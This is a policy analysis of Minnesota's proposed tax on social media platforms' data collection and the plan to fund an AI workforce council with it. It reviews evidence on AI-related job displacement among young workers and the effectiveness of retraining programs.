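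COST and the coalition also disagreed about whether platforms were already paying tax. Bernstein wrote that companies of this kind often avoid tax because their business is intangible. Wethekam and Nicely pointed out that Minnesota's corporate tax applies to companies with no office in the state, because it depends on where their customers are. Neither letter included a figure for what any platform paid Minnesota.

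Grant Hauschild, a DFL senator from northern Minnesota, compared data collection to mining, since mining companies there pay taxes that support local services. Zack Stephenson, another DFL legislator, compared social media to tobacco in the 1950s and 1960s and listed depression, eating disorders and self-harm among social media's effects (Minnesota House of Representatives, *House lawmakers eye tax on social media companies for collecting Minnesotans' data*, 2025).

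The tobacco analogy fits this tax badly, even if Stephenson was right about the harm. A cigarette tax raises the price of each pack, so people smoke less. Under the Minnesota bill, a platform would owe the same for a user who scrolled all night as for one who looked at two photos, and it would save nothing by making its feed less addictive. Kristin Robbins, a Republican representative, made a similar complaint in FOX 9's *Tax on social media proposed, impact debated by Minnesota lawmakers*, saying the bill "does nothing to stop what is a real harm". The tax could still compensate the state for costs that platforms impose, but the sponsors didn't tie the rates to any estimate of those costs.

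Other Republicans objected on principle. Drew Roach said that users know about the data mining and agree to it, and that the government shouldn't benefit from a problem. In the Senate, Jeremy Miller blamed the coming deficit on overspending, and Bill Weber expected local businesses to pay the tax through higher advertising prices, Minnesota Reformer reported.

The technology industry's witnesses and letter writers argued that the tax would break federal law and raise advertising costs. In a letter to the Minnesota House, TechNet, a lobbying group for technology executives, also said that platforms use data to help advertisers reach people and don't sell users' names and browsing histories. This was a fair correction to Rest, who repeatedly described companies as "selling" Minnesotans' information, but it didn't undermine a tax on collecting data. TechNet added that Minnesota's privacy law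 lets people demand that companies delete their data, so a platform might have to erase the records it needed to prove where someone lived.

Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, warned that companies might scale back free services such as Gmail, though the state's definition of a social media platform excludes email.

### What the broadcasters wanted

The Minnesota Broadcasters Association also testified. The Minnesota Senate Taxes Committee's *Minutes* (2025) list its president, Wendy Paulson, as a witness but don't record a position, and the Minnesota House Taxes Committee's *Minutes* (2025) don't record one either. Minnesota Broadcasters Association (2025) told members in its summer newsletter that Paulson had testified to make sure the bill did not include local broadcasters, a narrower aim than opposing the whole bill.

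Paulson told the House committee that stations collect data through site visits, newsletter sign-ups and advertising tools, and that larger ones might pass 100,000 users, according to Alpha News' *DFL proposal would establish first-of-its-kind excise tax on social media companies*. This was a sensible worry because Rest's bill defined a platform business loosely. The committee had just adopted an amendment, sought by the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce, clarifying that the tax was on social media platforms. Paulson welcomed it but said the association would keep evaluating the bill.

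Broadcasters compete with Facebook for advertising, so they had no obvious reason to protect it. In the same session they were lobbying for a tax credit for small businesses that advertise with local news outlets. Hauschild sponsored the tax credit in the Senate.

### Lost in the tied House

Both committees set the bill aside for possible inclusion in a larger tax package. The Senate then included it in its package, which a committee sent to the full chamber on 13 May, as Talwani (2025) reported in *Minn. Sens. Advance Social Media Tax, Ditch Film Credit Cut*. The House left the bill out of its package. Lisa Demuth, the Republican Speaker, said it was not "anything that we're looking for at this time", according to FOX 9's *Baby bonus, social media tax, sports betting squeeze into tax bills*.

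Negotiators dropped the tax before the budget passed in a special session in June. CBS News' *What bills did and didn't pass the Minnesota Legislature this year?* (2025) attributed this to deep Republican opposition in the tied House. The same Legislature did agree to require mental health warning labels on social media.

### From the deficit to AI

Rest and Gomez would have put the money in the general fund, where it could have helped close the deficit. Walz made one large change, which was to reserve the money for AI programs. By then the $6 billion deficit had shrunk to a shortfall that the state's surplus could cover, so the original argument for the tax was much weaker.

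Walz may therefore have started with a tax and then looked for a purpose for it. The rates were unchanged from 2025, with only small changes to the definitions. His proposal first sent the revenue to the general fund by mistake, probably because of wording left over from the old bill. Two weeks before his announcement, legislators had released another bill with the same rates, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 3550* (2026), which paired the tax with property tax refunds and one-time aid for public safety. It also sent the revenue to the general fund, and it did not mention AI.

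Walz didn't always mention jobs or AI either. Neither comes up in his remarks in Audacy's *Ads on social media may no longer be tax exempt*, which covers a radio interview apparently from the 2026 session. He argued that social media companies "datamine us" and make money from the advertising without being taxed on it, as Rest had argued the year before.

A kinder reading is that AI was Walz's real concern and Rest's bill was a convenient way to pay for it. Walz tied the money to a new program, giving up the flexibility of the general fund, where the next governor and Legislature could have spent it on anything. It's also normal for a governor who needs money for a program to look at tax bills already in circulation, particularly when the revenue department has already done the estimates.

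The second reading may well explain why Walz wanted the money, though the bills can't confirm or rule that out. But AI can't be the reason for the tax's design or its focus on social media companies, because legislators had settled both before Walz connected the tax to AI.

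## How much work has AI displaced so far?

Payroll records covering millions of American workers showed no broad loss of jobs to AI through June 2026, but they did show employers hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do. AI is a plausible cause, but nobody has established how much of the decline it explains, or counted the Minnesotans who have lost jobs to it. Walz's claim that "workers bear the costs" is therefore hard to support if he meant only layoffs, and easier if he also meant graduates who can't find a first job.

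### Exposure, displacement and slower hiring

A job is exposed to AI if AI can do some of its tasks. Displacement happens when a worker loses a job because of AI. Slower hiring happens when an employer doesn't fill a position it otherwise would have.

Suppose an insurer gives AI tools to its 20 claims clerks. All 20 are exposed to AI. If the insurer lays off three of them because the others can now handle the work, it has displaced three workers. If three retire instead and the insurer doesn't replace them, it has displaced nobody, but three people who would have been hired must look elsewhere.

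Researchers can estimate a job's exposure to AI by rating whether AI could do each of its tasks, without data on what has happened to the workers. To measure displacement, they need records of people leaving jobs, such as payrolls or unemployment claims, and some way to tell why they left. Slower hiring is harder to detect because a position that never opened leaves no record. Researchers have to estimate how much hiring there would have been without AI, usually from hiring in less exposed jobs.

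The largest estimates count jobs exposed to AI, and they vary a lot with the definition of exposure. In a 2024 study for *Minnesota Economic Trends*, two analysts at Minnesota's employment department (DEED) estimated that more than 1.6 million jobs in the state, about 56%, would be highly exposed, according to *Minnesota Employers and AI Part II*, an article from CareerForce, the state's network of job centers. Rosenthal and Rege's *The Highest Exposure in the Midwest* counted only workers in jobs where generative AI could complete more than half the tasks. Legislators heard at a hearing that this came to 813,000 workers, or 31%, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Workers could be shielded from AI-related job loss*. Aaron Rosenthal, research director at the think tank North Star Policy Action, has also said that nearly 500,000 workers, or 17%, are at "high risk" of an impact on their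 jobs, KFGO reported.

None of these is a forecast of layoffs. DEED counts genetic counselors as highly exposed because AI could help with nearly everything they do, but that help might make them more valuable to employers. The tax would raise roughly $95 million a year after collection costs, or about $117 per worker if Minnesota treated all 813,000 as needing help.

### The gap for young workers

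*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed US evidence. The three Stanford researchers used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

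Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

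The 19% gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations. It does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI. Young workers in these occupations became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large as for those in the least exposed occupations.

How people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do a task from those where they mostly use it for help. An increase of one standard deviation in having AI do the task was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for young workers, while using AI for help had no clear relationship with their employment. Base pay barely diverged, so young people who did get these jobs earned about as much as expected.

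### Other possible causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have argued that higher rates could explain part of the fall in entry-level hiring that has been blamed on AI, since firms hire less when borrowing costs more.

The Stanford researchers tested this by accounting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening well after rates peaked. This is good but not conclusive evidence against interest rates as the main cause. The sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on office work.

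Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs tend to employ college graduates, and accounting for that cuts the gap in half, to about 9 points. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work brings the estimate to 8 points, and the data can't rule out zero. This could mean that something else hurt recent graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. The data also fit the possibility that AI is especially good at what colleges teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

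Exposed occupations were also losing ground before ChatGPT, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues, 2026). Young workers in these jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, and some of the later decline reversed that gain. Of the 30-point relative fall since mid-2020, about 13 points returned them to their 2018 and 2019 level, and the other 17 took them below it.

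Remote work is another possible explanation, since new employees may be harder to train from a distance. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and hiring in data from job postings and online professional profiles. In the payroll data, the link remained after accounting for remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues called their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement*, their August 2026 summary. AI probably explains some of the gap, because no other explanation fits its timing, the ages of the people affected and the link to automation as well. But the 19% combines AI's effect with the effects of everything else that changed for young people in these jobs.

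### Why other studies found so little

Several studies found no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found none in Denmark when they linked 2023 and 2024 surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official employment records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment.

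The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was in wide use. It found no visible connection between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. According to Fortune, an update in early 2026 found that people from exposed jobs weren't staying unemployed any longer than before.

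Accounting for age removes much of the disagreement. In the payroll sample, workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations make up roughly 5% of all employees. Even a 21-point difference in their employment growth amounts to about 1% of total employment, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that Bharat Chandar, one of the three Stanford researchers, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations when he used a national household survey in 2025. That survey includes too few young people in each occupation to give a clear answer.

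The Danish researchers compared people who used chatbots with people who didn't, while the Stanford team compared occupations. Comparing users with non-users could miss a general fall in hiring, for instance if firms that haven't adopted AI recruit less because they expect to adopt it. Comparing occupations can overstate AI's effect by including anything else that hit office jobs harder. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before much of the US gap had opened.

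The mix of employers in the sample may matter most. The ADP clients included are larger than average and have more exposed jobs. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points, within the margin of error, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differed mainly in education, health care and public administration. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to every young worker in an exposed job, but it is more credible for employers like banks and software firms.

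There is less evidence of actual displacement. A study of unemployment insurance claims in California found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Clients can drop freelancers just by not ordering more work, so these declines may be an early sign of wider displacement or may be specific to freelancing.

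### When an employer blames AI

Counts based on layoff announcements are much higher than the numbers in these studies. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a running tally on a website that promotes degree programs, listed layoffs affecting more than 170,000 workers in 2026 by early October. It includes layoffs where companies or major news reports named AI or automation as a cause.

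A company's explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause. Executives who hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, a practice critics call "AI washing". Others have reasons to deny a connection. *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'* (Betz, 2026) reported that Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs in July while investing heavily in AI, and that the company said AI was not replacing the affected workers. That statement could be true even if AI led to the cuts, because a company may cut staff to pay for data centers without using AI to do their work.

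Better evidence would show that AI now does the laid-off workers' tasks and that similar employers without AI kept their staff. Rehiring would suggest that a company had overestimated what AI could do. By October, KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* was advising workers whose former employers wanted to rehire them.

### Minnesota's numbers

Minnesota's unemployment rate was 4.1% in December 2025, the last figure Minnesota DEED published before Walz's announcement. By April 2026 it was 4.5%, up 0.9 percentage points in a year. The national rate rose by only 0.1 points over the same year, to 4.3%. Before 2026, Minnesota's rate had exceeded the national one only once since 1978 (Casale and Dobbins, *Signs of Stress*, 2026).

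AI is a poor explanation for that difference, because employers in Wisconsin can buy the same software. Minnesota has the highest AI exposure in the Midwest by Rosenthal and Rege's measure, but it ranks only tenth in the country, KAXE (2026) reported. Casale and Dobbins suggested that the winter's federal immigration enforcement was part of the cause, since it closed businesses and kept people home from work. Between November and February, the state lost 4,300 construction jobs and 5,900 hospitality jobs, according to News From The States, and AI is not an obvious cause of losses in either industry. DEED's commissioner, Matt Varilek, also blamed tariffs in FOX 9's *Minnesota unemployment rate increases, job growth remains flat*.

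The industry figures are slightly stronger evidence that AI has displaced work. From January 2025 to April 2026, Minnesota's total employment grew by 0.7%, but three sectors with many office jobs shrank.

| Sector | Jobs, January 2025 | Jobs, April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 42,300 | 39,500 | −2,800 (−6.6%) |
| Financial activities | 188,200 | 184,100 | −4,100 (−2.2%) |
| Professional and business services | 371,000 | 368,900 | −2,100 (−0.6%) |

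These are the same broad industries in which the payroll and Census data agreed about young workers. But trade, transportation and utilities lost 6,400 jobs over the same period. The 9,000 jobs in the table are also a net change, which includes retirements, closures and work that companies moved to other states. Without data on workers' ages and occupations, there's no way to tell what share is due to AI.

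Minnesota's unemployment rate reached 4.6% in October, against 4.1% nationally, yet the state had added 38,844 jobs in a year and was growing at twice the national rate, according to La Raza Minnesota's *Minnesota generó casi 39 mil empleos en un año* (2026). The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households and the job count from a survey of employers, and the two had already diverged in the spring. DEED expects revisions published with the January 2027 figures to help show which was more accurate.

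The most direct local evidence of displacement comes from a survey of people who help Minnesotans look for work. In January 2026, 34% of 279 job counselors and other workforce staff said AI had affected clients' jobs or job searches in the previous three months, up from 23% in July 2025, according to CareerForce's *AI's growing impact on Minnesota job seekers revealed in new survey*. One reported a client who said AI had "replaced her and her entire team". Others described laid-off IT workers and new engineering graduates who couldn't find work. These accounts are second-hand, and the percentages count a counselor with one affected client the same as a counselor with fifty. The question also covered effects on job searches, such as employers using AI to screen résumés.

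CareerForce didn't name any of the employers. Rege and Rosenthal (2026) wrote in June, in *Minnesota’s missed opportunity on AI worker protections*, that Minnesota jobs "are already being lost to AI", but they didn't name employers or give a count either. Legislators considered but didn't pass a bill requiring employers to give notice before introducing technology that could displace workers, so the state still lacks those notices, the most obvious source of a count.

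### How many workers should the state have planned for?

By March 2026, research had shown that young workers in jobs exposed to AI were falling behind, while studies of the whole workforce had found little effect. Nearly a third of Minnesota's workers were highly exposed. The main finding since then is that the gap for young workers kept growing, though there was still no broad displacement by June.

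That evidence is consistent with a wide range of assumptions for 2027 to 2029. At the low end, AI might displace 1,000 Minnesotans a year. This equals 0.03% of the state's 3 million jobs, far too few to show up in the studies that found no overall effect.

For a high estimate, a planner could have used a forecast that CareerForce had already shared with Minnesota employers, in which industry leaders predicted that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of Minnesota's jobs, and 57% of those jobs are in the more exposed occupations, as in the payroll sample, that makes about 137,000 jobs, a rough stand-in for entry-level white-collar work. Losing half of them over five years would mean losing almost 14,000 a year.

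Layoff announcements since March suggest a middle case. Minnesota's 1.7% share of the 170,000 workers in Duarte's tally would be about 2,900 in nine months, or almost 4,000 a year. The tally may include workers outside the United States and layoffs that AI didn't cause, but it also misses AI-related layoffs that employers didn't attribute to AI.

| Assumption | Displaced Minnesotans per year | Total, 2027 to 2029 |
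|---|---|---|
| Too few for national studies to detect | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| AI-attributed layoffs continue at the 2026 rate | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Half of entry-level office jobs go within five years | 14,000 | 41,000 |

The most sensible budget would be based on the middle row and include a plan to expand quickly if the high case starts to happen. AI models in late 2026 are much more capable than those used during most of the period these studies cover, so past effects may be a poor guide to 2029. At $95 million a year, the tax would have provided about $24,000 per displaced worker in the middle case and less than $7,000 in the high one, even if the council had spent nothing on businesses.

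These totals leave out people who never got hired. If Minnesota's young workers had fallen behind by as much as those in the payroll sample, exposed occupations would have had about 29,000 fewer of them by June 2026 than if they had kept pace. Using the much smaller gap in the Census survey, the number would be about 5,000. The regional figures also suggest fewer than 29,000, because young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 9% in the Midwest and 21% in the West. Many of the young people who weren't hired will have found other work, and AI may not be why they had to. But a program open only to people with a layoff notice would miss all of them, even though the evidence of harm is strongest for this group.

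## What would the money have paid for, and does retraining work?

The governor's tax bill would have given a new council about $92 million a year to spend with few restrictions. Every use the bill listed went through employers, and it did not guarantee retraining for anyone. If the council had chosen retraining, the results would have depended heavily on the kind. In randomized trials, courses built around jobs in one industry raised participants' earnings by roughly 12% to 34%. In a national trial, access to ordinary federally funded training did not raise earnings within two and a half years.

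### Who would decide

The governor would control nine of the AI readiness council's 11 seats. Two would belong to the state's commissioners of employment and information technology, or people they sent instead, and both commissioners work for the governor. The governor would also appoint seven members:

- one from an organization that delivers workforce services
- one from an organization with experience in economic development
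- one representing business or economic development
- one from the University of Minnesota
- three experts in AI

The Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House would appoint one legislator each.

The bill did not reserve a seat for a union or for Minnesota State, the system of community and technical colleges where many laid-off workers would retrain. It also did not require the AI experts to be independent of companies that sell AI to employers.

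These sections of the bill would have taken effect the day after enactment, so Walz could have filled all seven seats before leaving office. The next governor would have chosen the two commissioners, including the employment commissioner, who would chair the council. The bill set no term lengths for members, so it was unclear how soon a new governor could replace Walz's choices.

The council would have to meet in public at least four times a year. It would review how AI was spreading in Minnesota, analyze the effect on workers and allocate the money. It would report to legislators each year from 15 February 2028 on who had received money and what the results were. By the first report, platforms would have paid a full year of tax, about $96 million on the state's estimates.

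The Minnesota Governor's Office expected the council to "help provide guidance", and Minnesota DEED told legislators that it would "recommend projects for funding". Under the bill, though, the council would allocate the money itself. Responsibility for a bad grant would then be spread among 11 people, most of them unelected, whereas the employment commissioner would be responsible if the council only gave advice.

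The March budget let DEED keep up to 5% for administration, while the bill allowed 3%, a difference of almost $4 million over FY 2028-29. The budget also allowed transfers to the Minnesota Forward Fund, according to Minnesota Management and Budget, but the bill's sections on the council and the account don't mention that fund. The state set it up in 2023 to help businesses make large investments and compete for federal money.

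The first draft of the House bill sent the tax revenue to the general fund. An amendment dated 21 April, the day before the bill's formal introduction, redirected it to the account (A26-0150).

### What the council could buy

The bill's instructions on spending are one sentence long. Under the Minnesota House of Representatives text, the council "must consider" using the money to engage businesses in softening AI's effects, help them adopt AI "if practical", "de-risk the hiring of workers", and support businesses that need to train people affected by AI in order to hire them.

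Helping a business adopt AI might save jobs by keeping the firm competitive, or it might eliminate them. The bill would not have required the council to find out which before paying.

"De-risk" presumably means sharing the cost of a new employee who might not work out, for instance by paying part of their wages for the first few months. This can backfire. In an experiment in Dayton, Ohio, some job seekers on welfare received vouchers that let employers claim a subsidy for hiring them. *Are Targeted Wage Subsidies Harmful?* (Burtless 1985) found that voucher holders were less likely to find work than similar people without vouchers, probably because employers took the voucher as a warning. A laid-off accountant would carry less stigma than a welfare recipient did in Dayton, but the council would still have been wise to pay employers without making workers advertise that AI had replaced them.

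Even the training money was for businesses with "training needs". A displaced worker couldn't apply to the account herself, but would benefit once an employer wanted to hire her and the council had approved a grant. With unemployment insurance, by contrast, the state has to pay anyone who meets its conditions, and anyone it turns down can appeal.

The council only had to consider these uses, so it could have rejected them all and paid colleges to retrain people directly. The bill set almost no limit on what the money could fund. Its section on the council refers to the section on the account for the money's purposes, and that section refers back to the one on the council. That leaves only the council's general mission to examine and mitigate AI's effects on the workforce and on economic development, which would allow a wide range of grants.

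### Was it sensible to leave this open?

There is a good case for flexibility, because in March 2026 nobody knew how many Minnesotans AI would displace or in which occupations. A council could direct money one year to graduates who had never been hired and the next year to call center staff, without waiting for a new law.

A legal right to benefits would also have required the state to decide which layoffs AI had caused. The federal government had to make similar decisions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Investigators at the US Department of Labor ruled on each group of workers, and some were more lenient than others, so whether people got help depended partly on who handled their case. AI's role in a layoff would be harder to judge than that of imports. An employer can cut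 staff because of AI, a weak market and an earlier hiring spree at once, and may not know how much each contributed.

The argument against this approach is that people without an organization behind them tend to do badly when a board awards grants. Businesses and training providers have staff who write applications, and the bill gave both groups seats on the council. Laid-off workers had no seat and no benefit to claim. The bill also didn't define success, so the council could have counted a firm's new software and a bookkeeper's new job as equally good results.

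A better draft could have reserved part of the money, perhaps half, for training and income support while keeping most of the flexibility. Legislators could have offered this help to anyone who had lost a job, or failed to find a first one, in an occupation listed as exposed to AI. The state would then need to know only what work a person did or trained for, which is far easier to establish than why an employer let someone go.

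### What federal training programs achieved

The largest randomized test of ordinary job training in the United States covered programs under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the main federal job training law until Congress replaced it in 2014. From 2011 to 2013, researchers randomly assigned about 35,000 job seekers in 28 local areas to one of three groups. According to *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023), the first group could get only core services, the second could also get help with job search and placement, and the third could also get funding for training if eligible.

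*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Kenneth Fortson, Dana Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reported results after 30 months. People who could see a career counselor earned more than people who had only the core services. Adding access to money for training did not raise earnings further.

This doesn't prove the courses were useless. Many people without access to WIA training money found a course anyway and paid for it another way, so the experiment compared groups whose training differed only modestly. Thirty months is also a short time to judge training, because people earn less while they study. *Further Education During Unemployment*, which followed laid-off workers in Ohio, found that those who enrolled in college earned less than similar workers for two years, then about 6% more in the third and fourth years. People who changed industries, especially to health care, accounted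 for most of the gain. But the study could only compare students with similar non-students, and people who choose to enroll may be more determined in ways that records don't show.

The WIA trial also shows why the council's annual reports would need a comparison group. The bill required the reports to include outcomes, but not a comparison with people who got no help. If a college reported that 70% of its trainees had found jobs, legislators might call the program a success, but 70% might have found work without the course, since most laid-off people eventually do.

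Evidence on TAA is more divided. The official evaluation, which Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet summarized in 2012, compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. Many had spent a long time in training and then looked for work in the weak job market after the 2008 financial crisis.

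Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) reached a much more favorable result by comparing workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones. Chance largely decided which investigator handled a case, so the two groups were otherwise much alike. Using census records on 300,000 workers, Hyman found that approval raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the tenth year.

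Hyman's method is the more convincing of the two. People who use a program like TAA often have the worst prospects, and in a matched comparison, their bad prospects can look like an effect of the program. TAA also paid people while they trained, so it is more expensive than a tuition grant. Hyman found signs that the lasting part of the gain came more from the training than from the extra benefits.

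TAA also offered wage insurance, which the council could have copied. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could get part of the difference in wages for up to two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compared people on either side of the age limit and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total. Wage insurance may be more useful to a 58-year-old claims adjuster than a two-year degree.

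### Training for a particular industry

The best results come from sectoral programs, which train people for specific jobs in one industry where local employers are hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) reviewed the randomized trials and found earnings gains of roughly 12% to 34%, some of which lasted for years. The gains came mostly from people getting better-paid jobs, and less from an increase in the number employed.

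These programs differ from a voucher for a college course in several ways. The providers know what local employers want and design the course around it. They also screen applicants, teach workplace skills as well as technical ones, and help with problems like childcare and transport. Trainees finish with a certificate that other employers in the industry recognize. Katz and colleagues think these certificates matter because a single employer has little reason to pay for skills that a worker can take to a competitor.

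A state can't guarantee large earnings gains just by funding sectoral training, because results vary a lot between providers, even within one trial. The WorkAdvance trial tested four providers, with 2,564 people in New York City, Tulsa and northeast Ohio. At Per Scholas, a New York organization that trains people for IT support, participants earned about 26% more in the second year than people who had applied but not won a place. Another New York provider, St. Nicks Alliance, produced no clear gain over the same period.

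The trials also measured the programs' effects only on motivated people who met the entry requirements, because providers turned away many applicants before the trials began, including people they thought unlikely to finish the course. A council that opened the same courses to everyone should expect smaller gains.

Most participants had also been earning low wages or nothing. A course that raises someone's pay from $18,000 a year to $23,000 is a success, but it offers little to an insurance underwriter who was earning $75,000.

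Year Up is the most relevant program for the young people with the clearest losses. It serves low-income people aged 18 to 24, who spend about six months in class and six months in an internship. David Fein and Jill Hamadyk reported in *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth* (2018) that participants were earning about 53% more than the control group a year and a half after entering the trial. But Year Up mainly serves people without degrees, while many of the young people shut out of occupations exposed to AI have just finished college.

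A harder problem for all of these results is that many of the jobs these programs trained people for are now among the most exposed to AI. Per Scholas trained people for IT support, and Year Up for jobs in IT, financial operations and customer service, which were good entry-level jobs in the 2010s. The method could still work if providers switched to nursing, electrical work or equipment repair. Minnesota already had a similar grant program, Drive for Five, which covers caring professions, education, manufacturing, technology and the trades. The council could have expanded it instead of creating a new program, though it should probably have been careful with the technology part.

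### Retraining people whose jobs AI can do

Hyman, Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph (2025) studied this group in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* Using records of more than 1.6 million periods of training under federal workforce programs from 2012 to 2023, they compared trainees' earnings before and after training with those of similar people who had received only job-search help.

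Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, but about 25% less than trainees from less exposed occupations. If training raised a warehouse worker's pay by $4,000 a year, a comparable office clerk could expect an increase of about $3,000.

Exposed workers who trained for occupations that use AI heavily had earnings gains 29% smaller than those who chose more general training. This is a concern for Walz's proposal because its stated purpose included preparing workers for "increased artificial intelligence utilization". Laid-off clerks who train to work with AI may have to compete with people who have stronger technical backgrounds.

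People weren't randomly assigned to training, so some of the gain could come from differences between those who train and those who only look for work. Almost all of the period also came before employers widely used capable AI systems. The data can show how well people from exposed occupations learned new work, but not how they would fare if AI were taking over their old and new jobs at the same time.

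The gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers and more willing to hire someone with a new certificate. In a weak job market, the same course could be worth much less. A retraining fund may therefore achieve least when the most people need it, which is a reason to pay for wage insurance or income support as well.

### How many people could the money train?

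After collection costs and DEED's 3%, about $92.4 million of the estimated revenue for FY 2028 would be left for programs.

WorkAdvance cost between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant in the early 2010s. Prices have risen by about 40% since then, so the higher figure would be about $9,400 today. Adding $500 a week for the trainee's living expenses over 26 weeks would bring the cost to $22,400. Year Up cost about $28,300 per participant, or nearly $40,000 in today's money.

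The table sets these costs against two of the assumptions about displacement from the previous section, 4,000 and 14,000 displaced Minnesotans a year.

| Program | Cost per person | People per year | Share of 4,000 displaced | Share of 14,000 displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral course | $9,400 | 9,800 | All | 70% |
| Sectoral course with living costs | $22,400 | 4,100 | All | 29% |
| Year-long program with internship | $39,600 | 2,300 | 58% | 17% |

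In the middle case, the tax could have paid for good training and half a year of living costs for every displaced worker, with almost nothing left over. Many of them would find work without training, which would free up money for young people who had never been hired. The state could also have funded more places if employers had shared the cost. Employers covered 59% of Year Up's costs in return for interns, and on the same terms the state could have paid for about 5,700 places a year. But if the council had given half of its money to businesses for adopting AI, each figure in the third column would fall by half.

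Minnesota would probably have run short of good training providers before it ran short of money. The four providers in the WorkAdvance trial took two years to enroll about 1,300 people in its program group. Training 9,800 people a year would mean enrolling more than seven times that number every year, in a single state. New providers would have to build relationships with employers from nothing, and the trials offer little evidence of how well that would go. The council could have let money build up in the account while providers grew, since unspent money carried over from year to year.

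How long the benefits last also matters. A course that costs $9,400 and raises someone's pay by $2,000 a year takes almost five years to pay for itself. If the increase disappears after two years, the course never pays for itself, although the trainee, who paid nothing for it, is still better off.

### When dedicated money replaces other money

Even if the council had spent every dollar from the new account on training, total spending on training might have risen by less than that amount. Suppose the state spends $60 million a year from its general fund on job training, and the new account adds $92 million. Legislators who need money for schools could cut the $60 million to $30 million and point out that training still gets twice as much as before. The account would have spent all $92 million on training, as promised, but the total would have risen by only $62 million. The other $30 million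 would in effect have paid for schools.

Walz's budget made a swap of this kind. It cut general fund spending on Twin Cities transit by $40 million in FY 2028-29. Minnesota Management and Budget said the regional transit agency was expected to use other sources instead, "such as the regional transportation sales tax or reserves". Legislators had created that sales tax in 2023 to pay for transportation. The budget also moved $71 million into the general fund from a special account for loans to long-term care providers. An AI readiness account with a large unspent balance would have been an obvious source of money during a shortfall, and the state was already forecasting one for FY 2028-29.

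State lotteries provide some evidence of how much earmarked money fails to increase spending on its stated purpose. Many states reserve lottery profits for schools. William Evans and Ping Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, estimated that each dollar of those profits raised school spending by 50 to 70 cents. If Minnesota's account had worked the same way, $92 million would have added about $46 million to $64 million to spending on its stated purpose. That is still more than a tax paid into the general fund would probably add.

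Nothing in the bill guarded against this. Legislators could have included a maintenance-of-effort clause, which makes new money conditional on the state keeping up its existing spending. Federal grants to states often carry one, and it works because Congress can withhold the money. But a state can repeal its own clause whenever the budget gets tight, so the clause would have done little more than force legislators to make the cut openly.

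The Senate's version kept a social media tax but put the revenue in the general fund instead of dedicating it, according to *S.F. No. 5052* (Pollock, Silvia and colleagues, 2026), a summary by Senate staff. The same bill raised homeowners' property tax refunds by 12% for one year, at a cost of $100.8 million. The Greater Minnesota Partnership, which lobbies for communities outside the Twin Cities, told its members that the social media tax would largely pay for the refunds. The Minnesota Department of Revenue's *Senate Omnibus Bill* (2026) supports this, estimating that the Senate's tax would raise $93.9 million in its first fiscal year. It listed no money for an AI readiness account.

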